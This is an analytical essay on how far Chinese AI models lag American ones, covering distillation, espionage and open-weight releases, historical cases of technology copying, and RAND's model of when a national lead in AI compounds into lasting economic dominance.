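A rival that can't buy the leader's best model can still learn from it. In 2026 most estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, even though Chinese developers had fewer advanced chips. Copying is part of the reason the gap wasn't larger, and the American and Chinese governments disagree about how big a part.

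### What a copier gets, and what it doesn't

Ideas spread most easily when they are published, but rivals can learn that something is possible from a product launch alone. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 and hid most of their written reasoning. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published how it had trained it. Readers of such a paper still need chips, data and good engineers. China has plenty of engineers. About 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026).

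People who change jobs bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later it had more revenue than OpenAI. They brought their know-how but not OpenAI's chips or customers, so catching up took years of investors' money. Staff moves probably matter more between companies than between countries, because changing employers is easier than emigrating.

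Reverse engineering means working out from a product how its maker built it. This is quick for the visible parts of AI products. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI and Google had similar tools by the end of June. Machines are much harder to reverse engineer. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype, which produced the right kind of light but hadn't yet made a working chip.

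Distillation copies a model's behaviour without revealing how the model works inside. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve a model from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. A developer pays for each expensive answer once and can then train on it as often as it likes. But the new model doesn't acquire all of the original's abilities, and its developer still needs computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

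Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would let a rival copy more at once than any other method. The rival would have a model as good as the leader's, but would need chips to run it and would get little help with building the next one. Spies can also steal other technical information. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology, including its chips and data centres.

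Some developers give their weights away. Anyone with enough chips can use these open-weight models to start from close to the frontier, which limits how far behind a company or country has to be. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that the copying goes in both directions, with prominent American developers now building products on Chinese open models. Users don't get the training data or methods, though, and they depend on the developer to release the next version. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that some large commercial users now have to negotiate separate licences for Chinese models, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best ones.

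A follower mostly has to buy, make or smuggle its chips. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, although Chinese government spending makes the real difference smaller. A follower can therefore have a model nearly as good as the leader's but be able to run far fewer copies of it.

### How many months behind?

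Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one capability index. For each day since 2023, it calculates how much earlier the best American model was at the level of that day's best Chinese model. It makes a similar comparison between open-weight and closed models. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), fits its own scale to 16 benchmarks, some of them not public. The blogger scaling01 (2026) used Epoch AI's method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* to place Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026.

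| Follower | Period | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |

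Open-weight models are estimated to be three months behind and Chinese models seven, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. This is partly because the open-weight comparison is more generous. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag for early 2026 rises from four months to six. The average gap in that period was 8 index points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

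On public rankings, the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during 2026, at least until the autumn. Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference in scores at 10% to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In July, Kimi K3 beat the best American models on sale in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the gap was about 3% by October.

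These percentages are hard to interpret. The Stanford AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026), so the figure depends heavily on which tests one picks. A small gap in scores can also hide a large gap in error rates. A model that scores 94% makes twice as many mistakes as one that scores 97%.

The trend is less clear when the gap is measured in months. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open models rose slightly, and the other estimates use different methods, so they can't be combined into a trend. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be as long as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. From this record, I think China gained ground in the middle of the year and may have started to lose it again by the end.

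### What the months leave out

Most published lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The clock-time lead is how long the follower will take, starting today, to reach the leader's current level, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose the leader gains 20 points a year, the follower gains 10, and they are 10 points apart. The leader passed the follower's current level six months ago, but the follower needs a year to reach the leader's.

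scaling01 estimated both for Kimi K3. Looking back, it was about five months behind. Looking forward, the trends suggested that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview nine to eleven months after that model's announcement in April 2026. Part of the difference arises because Mythos Preview was so far ahead of Kimi K3 that it didn't affect the backward measure at all.

Developers can also train for the tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known public science test, close to the 91% scored by Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but only 44% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, where Opus 4.6 scored 60%. No outside comparison includes models that American companies keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview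 from late February, six weeks before the company announced it.

For customers, however, the gap may be smaller than the lag in months suggests. By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind on an index that favours everyday coding and office tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. A business that needs a decent model at a low price has little reason to care who leads in advanced mathematics, so a company can be well ahead in research and still struggle to charge more for ordinary work.

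The lag also differs by field and can close suddenly. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint British and American evaluation, tested whether models could turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 out of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. That would make sense if the American models on sale refuse to write such attacks, because a model trained on their answers would then learn little about writing them.

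Yet in September an American AI company reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. This was one company's test of a foreign competitor in one field, but it suggests that Zhipu caught up in five months, much faster than the overall trend implied. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that a safe six-month lead no longer exists in cybersecurity.

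### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. The House Homeland Security Committee repeated the accusation in November, in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The report cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had collected the models' answers through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Anthropic had said in February that three Chinese companies conducted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

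At private talks in Chengdu in July, American officials had already warned their Chinese counterparts that some of this collecting could amount to theft of intellectual property, AsiaOne reports. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and developers elsewhere use it too, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict it.

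One US official told Reuters that Washington considers copying the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, and said it was only one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side offered a measurement of how much copying contributed.

scaling01 made a rough attempt by looking for a point at which Chinese progress sped up unnaturally. On the index of everyday tasks, Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. Large-scale distillation could explain that. But so could the fact that it is easier to catch up than to lead, or that developers can train directly for the tests in this index. The comparison also used the two fastest-growing Chinese companies, which would make any country look good.

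The Reuters documents show that distillation is common, but they don't show that it is decisive. The Shanghai researchers' 10,750 examples improved a model that Alibaba had already trained on trillions of words. I would guess that distillation accounts for months of progress rather than years, but nobody outside the companies can really tell.

For a leader hoping to pull away, how much its rivals depend on copying matters more than the size of the present gap. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, and ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A follower that relies on distillation would slow down too, because it would have nothing new to copy, and it would have trouble ever taking the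 lead. If the follower's capability is mostly homegrown, the leader would lose customers by guarding its models' outputs and gain little time.

### Spinning machines, atom bombs and catch-up growth

Britain tried for more than a century to stop others from copying its industry. A 1719 law made it a crime to recruit skilled craftsmen to work abroad, and from 1774 Parliament banned exports of textile machinery. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, left anyway in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had spinning machines running in Rhode Island, built largely from memory. William Cockerill, another English mechanic, did much the same in what is now Belgium. Parliament let craftsmen emigrate freely from 1824 and dropped the last machinery bans in 1843. By the 1870s the American economy was bigger than Britain's.

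Slater's machines came about twenty years after Richard Arkwright patented the original. That is a long lead by the standards of AI, but economies grew slowly at the time, so Britain's lead never became overwhelming. At 2% growth a year, a country twenty years ahead is only about 1.5 times as rich as its follower.

The Soviet Union tested its first atom bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. The design was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb, thanks to spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. But spies couldn't supply uranium or reactors, and getting those took much of the four years. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that without the intelligence the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did.

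Most copying is slower than this. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Newer technologies spread faster. A country counted as adopting steamships once it used them, even if it couldn't build them. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries have been getting new technologies progressively sooner, but that the gap in how much rich and poor countries use them has grown.

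Whole economies can catch up, but it takes decades. Japan's output per person rose from about a fifth of the American level in 1950 to about two thirds in 1973. South Korea went from about a tenth in 1960 to about two thirds today, and China from around a twentieth in 1980 to somewhat over a quarter. In the earlier model of copying, a follower closes a fixed fraction of the gap each year. If the gap is measured in logarithms, Japan closed about 6% a year, which would leave it 17 years behind in the long run. China closed about 2% a year, which would leave it 50 years behind.

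These figures include the time needed to build factories, roads and schools, so they understate how fast ideas spread. They still show that a country can be only half a year behind in AI models while being half a century behind in output per person. In a contest between countries, the gap in output may matter more.

### Would copying speed up too?

In all of these cases, people did both the inventing and the copying. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, disagreed about what happens once AI does most of both. They disagreed partly about whether followers would have capable AI of their own, and partly about the individual channels.

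Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to mostly stop. If AI does the research, hardly any humans know the secrets, and a human spy can't join a research team made up of AI copies. A project with better AI should also be harder to hack. Davidson agreed, but thought spies and hackers had never accounted for much of what rivals learned. In his view, companies gave away more by selling a product and publishing something about it, as OpenAI did with o1.

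Rivals could still learn from the leader's products, but Kokotajlo expected human engineers to be too slow. If technology advanced at 100 times today's pace, then in the six months it took rivals to copy a product, the leader would make progress that would now take 50 years. Davidson thought AI would help copiers at least as much as inventors, because copiers start with more clues.

Many outcomes are possible between these positions. If the follower's AI makes copying ten times faster, copying takes 18 days instead of six months, and the copy is five years out of date. That is bad for the follower but not hopeless. Kokotajlo doubted that the follower's AI would help even that much. In the AI 2027 scenario, when the leader's AI has made software research 100 times faster, a project six months behind has AI that is still worse at research than the best humans.

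The follower might not need its own AI, though. Davidson pointed out that if two American projects compete for customers, a German company could rent the best available AI and use it to copy American machines. A project without competitors would have good reason to refuse to rent out its AI, and Kokotajlo expected it to keep its best systems for itself.

Davidson also thought that the new machines wouldn't all be in the leading country. AI is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and equipment, most of which are elsewhere. The leader's companies would make more money by building robots in Europe as well, where governments could tax them and local suppliers could learn from them. Kokotajlo answered that Europeans once built many railways and factories in their colonies without making the colonies their equals.

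I think both are right about different hosts. Colonies couldn't set conditions, but China for decades let foreign carmakers build cars there only in joint ventures with Chinese companies. A factory abroad spreads technology if the host government has bargaining power, and a government facing a vastly more capable AI project may not have much.

Some know-how is hard to copy even with very good AI. Davidson expected that a leading project would lose many months if it tried to do without ASML, because much of what the company knows is in its employees' heads or on computers with no internet connection. By the same reasoning, followers would have trouble copying the leader's best machines.

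The two views predict different lags as AI progress speeds up. Under the earlier model of copying, doubling the pace of AI progress should halve the follower's lag in months if copying speeds up equally, and leave it unchanged if copying doesn't speed up. So far the lag of open-weight models has grown from three months to four, while METR's central estimates put AI progress at 1.4 to 1.9 times its earlier pace. That is a little closer to what Kokotajlo would expect, but it is a weak test. Epoch AI's figures end in May, and its index shows the frontier advancing in a straight line, without the acceleration METR found.

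If Chinese models fall to nine months behind after the crackdown on distillation, that will be some evidence that their developers were relying on answers from American models, and that a leader can widen its lead by withholding them. But Washington announced tighter limits on chip sales in the same autumn, so it will be hard to separate the effects of the two policies.

The most useful figure would be the time between the first sale of a new robot or chipmaking machine and the first working copy by a rival that has good AI. If that time falls from years to weeks, Davidson is right about copying hardware, the kind of copying that matters most in an industrial race. Evidence from language models can't settle this, because a developer can copy a model's behaviour without building any hardware.

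## When does a model predict lasting dominance?

Better research tools, reinvested income and wider use of AI can all widen a lead, while copying narrows it. Whether the lead grows depends on the relative strength of these forces, and comparing them takes a model that includes all four. Sytsma (2026) built one for the research organisation RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The model describes two competing economies, each a country or a bloc, so it doesn't cover competition between companies.

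A decisive economic advantage is a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening a lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Sytsma distinguishes this from a first-mover advantage, which is a temporary initial lead. A country five times as rich as its rival does not have a decisive economic advantage if the ratio is falling, while a country that is 10% richer may have one. The term covers only resources, and Sytsma leaves open whether the leader could turn them into political or military power.

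### Four gaps

The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in four things:

- technology (Δx), meaning how much each unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI does the work
- deployment (Δz), meaning how much labour the economy has per person once its AI workers are included
- hardware (Δh), meaning the chips, data centres and power available to run AI
- capital (Δκ), meaning all other productive equipment per person.

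Sytsma assumes that AI can do any work a person can. If there are *a* AI workers per person, each doing the work of *η* people, the economy has 1 + *ηa* units of labour per person. For example, if *a* = 4 and *η* = 2, it has nine units per person.

All the gaps are in logarithms. A gap of 0 means the two economies are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The gap in income per person is

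Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz),

where α is capital's share of income, about 0.3. Suppose the leader's technology becomes twice as good and nothing else differs. The leader is at first 1.6 times as rich. Investors then build more equipment where it earns more, until the leader also has twice as much equipment and twice the income. At that point Δy is simply Δx + Δz. Sytsma runs one version of the model in which investors do this at once and another in which it takes many years.

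The other three gaps change according to these equations:

dΔx/dt = φ + λ_x Δx + β min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ Δx + λ_z Δz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μ Δy + λ_h Δh

| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λ_x | How the technology gap affects its own growth: negative if copying shrinks it, positive if better technology widens it faster than rivals copy | −0.30 to 0.50 |
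| λ_z | How fast the deployment gap shrinks as the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ_h | How fast the hardware gap shrinks as the follower builds | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning: how much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

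A λ_x of −0.14, for example, means the technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. The technology equation includes a "min" because a country learns only from AI that it runs, and it can't run more than its hardware allows.

### The deployment flywheel

If the head starts have ended and hardware is plentiful, better technology leads to wider use, which improves the technology. Sytsma calls this loop a flywheel.

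Copying works against it. For a given deployment gap, the technology gap settles where learning adds as much as copying removes, at Δx = (β/|λ_x|)Δz. In the same way, a given technology gap supports a deployment gap of Δz = (ρ/|λ_z|)Δx. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies the lead by βρ/(λ_xλ_z), and the lead compounds if this is more than 1:

βρ > λ_xλ_z.

To find out how fast the lead grows, assume that both gaps grow at the same rate s. The two equations then give

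(s − λ_x)(s − λ_z) = βρ.

Since λ_z is always negative in Sytsma's simulations, s is positive in two cases. Either λ_x is positive, so the technology gap widens on its own as in an intelligence explosion, or the product of the two feedbacks exceeds the product of the two decay rates. Dominance can therefore happen without an intelligence explosion, even if the follower steadily copies the leader's technology and adopts AI itself.

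In an invented example, the decay rates are −0.14 for technology and −0.20 for deployment, so the threshold is 0.028. The leader starts out 1.5 times as rich.

| Each feedback | Product | Yearly change in the gap (in logarithms) | Leader's relative income after 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.0225 | −1.7% | 1.45 times | 1.33 times |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | +3.2% | 1.61 times | 2.17 times |

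The leader has a decisive economic advantage only in the second row. Even there, the gap in logarithms takes about 21 years to double, and the leader needs about 75 years to become 100 times as rich. After five years, the two cases still differ so little that a deep recession in one country could hide the difference.

The country with the better technology may also end up as the follower. In the second row, suppose one country's technology is twice as good, but its rival uses so much more AI that it has more than about 2.2 times as much labour per person. The rival then pulls away. Sytsma's simulations don't cover this case, because the leader in them never has a disadvantage in deployment or hardware.

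*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates competition between China and the United States and reaches a similar result in a different way. The United States stays ahead as long as AI mainly assists human workers. Once AI works independently, growth depends mostly on how many AI agents a country has and how capable they are, and China narrows the gap or, under some conditions, overtakes the United States. China's gains follow largely from the assumption that its number of agents keeps growing quickly.

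### When a hardware shortage helps the leader

A shortage of chips or power might seem to help the follower, since the leader can't make full use of its better AI. But the leader is also richer and can buy more hardware, which lets it run more AI, learn more and become richer still. If capital adjusts quickly, the lead compounds when

βμ > λ_x(λ_h + μ).

The left side is the strength of the loop from income to hardware to learning. The right side is how fast copying shrinks the technology gap, multiplied by how fast the hardware gap shrinks after allowing for the leader's extra purchases. Slow investment delays the result but does not change this threshold.

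With the earlier decay rate of −0.14 for technology, a rate of −0.20 for hardware and a learning feedback of 0.20, the lead compounds if μ is above about 0.082. In Sytsma's scaling, this corresponds to spending about 8% of output a year on AI infrastructure, close to the 10% he uses to represent wartime mobilisation. With learning feedback at its maximum of 1, about 2.5% would be enough. The biggest technology companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, which is a little over 2% of US output, though they spend some of it abroad. So at today's spending, a lead can compound through hardware only if the country's technology improves very quickly through use.

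A hardware shortage can also stop a lead from growing. In Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario, all three decay rates are −0.15, learning is 0.2, the feedback from technology to deployment is 0.4, and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the lead would compound, because the product of learning and feedback is 0.08, well above the threshold of 0.0225. With scarce hardware, the lead shrinks by about 2% a year, because the leader's extra income doesn't buy enough chips.

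### Four thousand runs

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the table and simulated 20 years of competition. There were 4,000 runs, 500 for each combination of four head-start lengths and the two investment speeds.

Some of the ranges are based on history. The rate at which deployment gaps shrink is based on smartphones, which took four years to spread from 10% to 50% of users. The rate for hardware is based on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. There was no evidence for the two flywheel feedbacks, so Sytsma let them take any value from 0 to 1.

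This range for β is generous. Before any copying, a country with twice its rival's labour per person improves its technology about 14 percentage points a year faster than the rival if β is 0.20, and 69 points faster if β is 1.

The leader became at least 100 times as rich per person as the follower in 2,024 runs, or 51%. Starting from equality, a 100-fold gap takes a continuously compounded growth advantage of 23 percentage points a year for 20 years. With that gap, a leader with 4% of the world's people would produce about 80% of world output if the follower were everyone else. In another 28% of runs, the lead was still compounding after 20 years, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer per person. The remaining 21% converged.

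| Length of head start | Share reaching a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The share that converged stayed between 20% and 24% in every case. A longer head start produces an extreme gap sooner, but it doesn't change whether the lead compounds, which depends only on the feedbacks and decay rates. In this model, a country three months ahead can be almost as likely to win as one two years ahead.

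Almost all of the 100-fold gaps came from technology that feeds itself, which was present in 1,942 of them. The hardware loop produced 80, and the flywheel alone produced two. The flywheel's threshold is easy to reach, since about 87% of random pairs of feedbacks between 0 and 1 would pass it with the decay rates in the illustration. But as deployment grows, the leader usually runs short of hardware, and the hardware loop takes over.

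Sytsma's shorter article on the study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that a 100-fold gap takes a median of about 10 years to open in runs where technological progress speeds up further progress. The fastest of these runs take about three years, and the median for the other runs is 14.5 years. These times are counted from when AI can already replace human labour, not from today.

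### How much depends on one range

The 51% depends on the ranges Sytsma chose, especially the one for λ_x, so it isn't a probability. Sytsma drew λ_x from −0.30 to 0.50. Five eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs began with a self-reinforcing technology gap. Around 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500 or so. If Sytsma had drawn λ_x from −0.30 to 0.10 instead, the overall share would have been below a quarter.

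The upper limit of 0.50 comes from Forethought's work on software explosions. Sytsma starts with software that doubles in efficiency every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year. He assumes that automated research makes progress four times as fast, which adds three times the original rate. He also assumes that half of the extra progress matters for the wider economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of its gain after rivals copy it. The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5.

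The two fractions are largely guesses. Another problem is that the calculation gives the speed at which the leader pulls away, whereas λ_x is that speed divided by the size of the gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The calculation would imply a higher λ_x if the lead were smaller and a lower one if it were larger.

A more direct estimate can use Forethought's r, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Once AI does all the research, the growth rate of software is proportional to its level raised to the power 1 − 1/r. Before copying, two projects that are close together should therefore have

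λ_x ≈ g(1 − 1/r),

where g is how fast software is growing. With g at 1.4 and r at 1.2, this is about 0.23. With r at 0.7 it is −0.6. Copying then has to be subtracted. If it closes the gap at 0.14 a year, the first case leaves a λ_x of about 0.09, which is positive but far below Sytsma's maximum.

If copying is much faster than that, the technology gap can shrink even during a software explosion. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. To fit those figures, copying has to close about 10.6% of the capability gap each month, a rate of almost 1.3 a year. That is more than four times the fastest decay rate in Sytsma's range, and it would make λ_x about −1 in the example above.

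The two models differ partly because Sytsma's technology gap covers a whole economy, while the other model covers only the best AI systems, which are easier to copy than factories. The six- and 12-month figures are also judgements from a scenario. But the comparison shows how much the forecast of dominance depends on whether AI progress mainly helps the country that makes it.

Cunningham (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, models the feedback loops within AI research and finds that acceleration depends on the product of the strengths of the links in each loop, much as in Sytsma's flywheel. A rough calculation with existing data suggests that the loops aren't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. Cunningham also allows for AI that improves more on AI research benchmarks than at other valuable work. Such progress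 would add little to the technology gap in Sytsma's model.

### Could the follower still stop it?

Sytsma replayed the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap, starting from when the leader was five times as rich as the follower. In each replay, the follower tries one of two policies. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to expand, which slows its research and investment. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other markets through technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on access to platforms.

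| Runs in which | Weak denial | Medium denial | Strong denial | Strong containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology feeds itself | 3% | 6% | 12% | 1% |
| It doesn't | 30% | 68% | 93% | 19% |

*Share of 100-fold gaps that the policy prevented within the 20 years.*

Denial has little effect when advances in technology lead to further advances. In those runs, where strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years. This is partly because Sytsma assumes that strong denial lowers λ_x by 0.06, while λ_x can be as high as 0.50 in these runs. The policy could therefore make λ_x negative in only about one in eight of the original draws. A policy that stopped the leader's research would do better.

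In these runs, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the extreme gaps if the follower starts early enough, compared with 12% if it starts at the fivefold mark. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but this fits the hardware runs less well. In those runs, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, while at the fivefold mark weak denial prevents 30% of the extreme gaps and strong denial prevents 93%.

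It is also unclear how a country with a fifth of the leader's income per person would impose such a policy. That country would need to control something the leader can neither make nor buy elsewhere.

### Would the lead ever stop growing?

The equations are linear, so they put no upper limit on growth. If the feedbacks in the earlier illustration were 0.50 each, the leader's income would go from 1.5 times its rival's to 100 times in about seven years, and to more than 60,000 times in ten. A real economy would run short of land, energy or materials before then, but none of these limits growth in the model.

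Followers might also catch up faster when they are further behind, since there is more to copy. Sytsma concedes in a footnote that this would turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap. However, a fairly small change in how copying works can reduce near-total dominance to an ordinary difference between countries. In the illustration with feedbacks of 0.20, if each decay rate rises by a tenth of its original value every time the leader's advantage in that area is multiplied by 2.7, the lead levels off when the leader is about 50 times as rich. If each decay rate rises by half of its original value instead, the lead levels off at 2.2 times.

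Development economists have long thought that backwardness has an advantage, because a country further behind the leader can copy more easily. In the model in *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026), a country that kept growing more slowly than the leader would fall so far behind that copying became very easy, and its growth would pick up again. In the long run, every country in the model grows as fast as the technological frontier, and education, institutions and access to credit determine how far behind the frontier it stays.

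A simple formula from Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps's work in 1966 puts the earlier model of copying in terms of growth rates. Let R be how many times better the leader's technology is, and suppose that the follower improves only by copying, at a rate of c(R − 1). The gap stops growing when this equals the leader's growth rate g, so

R = 1 + g/c.

If g and c are both 2%, the leader's technology settles at twice the follower's. If AI raises the leader's growth to 20% and leaves c unchanged, it settles at 11 times the follower's. The follower then also grows at 20% a year but never gets closer.

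But a follower with more to copy may still be unable to copy it. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) studied 1,097 five-year periods across different countries. Countries in the lowest group for productivity took an average of 44 years to leave it, while those in the lowest group for capital took 16. Countries with below-average levels of education and skills took 79 years to leave the lowest productivity group, compared with 28 for the rest. Imam and Temple don't claim that education caused the difference. They conclude that AI will help poor countries catch up only if it makes learning, adapting and using knowledge easier in places where those abilities are weak.

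This evidence suggests that Sytsma's constant decay rates may be about right, or even too favourable, for a poor country. They are harder to defend for a follower such as China, which has skilled engineers, large factories and its own frontier AI developers.

The model also assumes that AI replaces human labour perfectly, a simplification that affects the size of the gap. Sytsma shows that dominance remains possible if AI is only a good substitute, because people matter less and less as AI workers multiply. That doesn't hold if production needs both people and AI. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, an economy that starts with equal amounts of human and AI labour can at most double its effective labour, however many AI workers it adds. This would tightly limit the deployment gap, though the technology gap could still grow.

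The other is trade. In the model, the follower can't buy the leader's cheaper goods or rent its AI, except to the extent that the decay rates allow for this. Renting that AI would help the follower copy the leader, as Davidson argued, but would also give the follower less reason to develop its own.

### Gaps that widen and then freeze

Other recent models predict a large gap that eventually stops growing. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença 2026), a technical note from the funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that machines gradually take over more tasks as they become cheaper. Rich countries automate first because their labour is expensive and their machines are cheap to run. Poorer countries follow the same path D years later.

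In the central scenario, growth in rich countries rises from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years, and poorer countries get the same 16-point boost ten years later. The delay makes a poorer country's income fall further and further behind what it would have been with immediate automation. The ratio stops growing after 25 years, at

exp(0.16 × 10) ≈ 5.

The ratio then stays at five, because nothing in the model reduces it. A five-year delay would leave a ratio of only 2.2, while a 20-year delay would leave one of about 25. If machines could take over only half of the tasks people now do, growth would peak at 7.7%, and a ten-year delay would leave a ratio of less than 2.

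This is the earlier case of two economies on the same accelerating path, except that here the model explains the length of the lag:

D = h × log₂(cost disadvantage).

Here h is how long it takes for the cost of machines to halve, and the cost disadvantage is how many times higher the cost of machines relative to labour is in the poorer country. If machine costs halve every three years and the disadvantage is tenfold, the delay is about ten years. If they halve every 18 months, the delay is about five years. So faster progress shortens the poorer country's delay, which is the opposite of what Kokotajlo expects for technology that rivals have to copy.

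The difference is that Latham-Proença's poorer country buys the machines, so it doesn't need to invent or copy them. The prices it pays fall as fast as prices in the leading country. If the leader refused to sell, or charged as much as its customers would pay, the formula would no longer give the delay.

Models that assume AI has less dramatic effects predict smaller or temporary differences between countries. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) finds that AI could boost growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries, depending on their industries, readiness and access to data and technology. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) finds that advanced economies adopt AI earlier, while poorer ones first face a higher cost of capital and adopt it later. The resulting divergence may last a long time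 but is temporary. This rise in the cost of capital, which Sytsma's model leaves out, could add to the leader's advantage when followers most need to invest.

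## Could a leading country, or a single company, outgrow the rest of the world?

Sytsma's model compares income per person, so its leader could be a small country that produces little of the world's output. Tom Davidson's 2025 essay for Forethought is about total output. He tentatively concludes that the country that leads in AI, presumably the United States or China, could probably come to produce nearly all of it. But the country would have to make a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading, and he isn't sure it would.

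### Does the biggest economy pull away?

The argument depends on growth that keeps speeding up. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) explains why this might happen. World output has grown faster and faster over the last 10,000 years, although income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. For most of history, extra output fed more people, who produced more output and had more ideas. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that can do any human job would restore it, because an economy could then build more workers.

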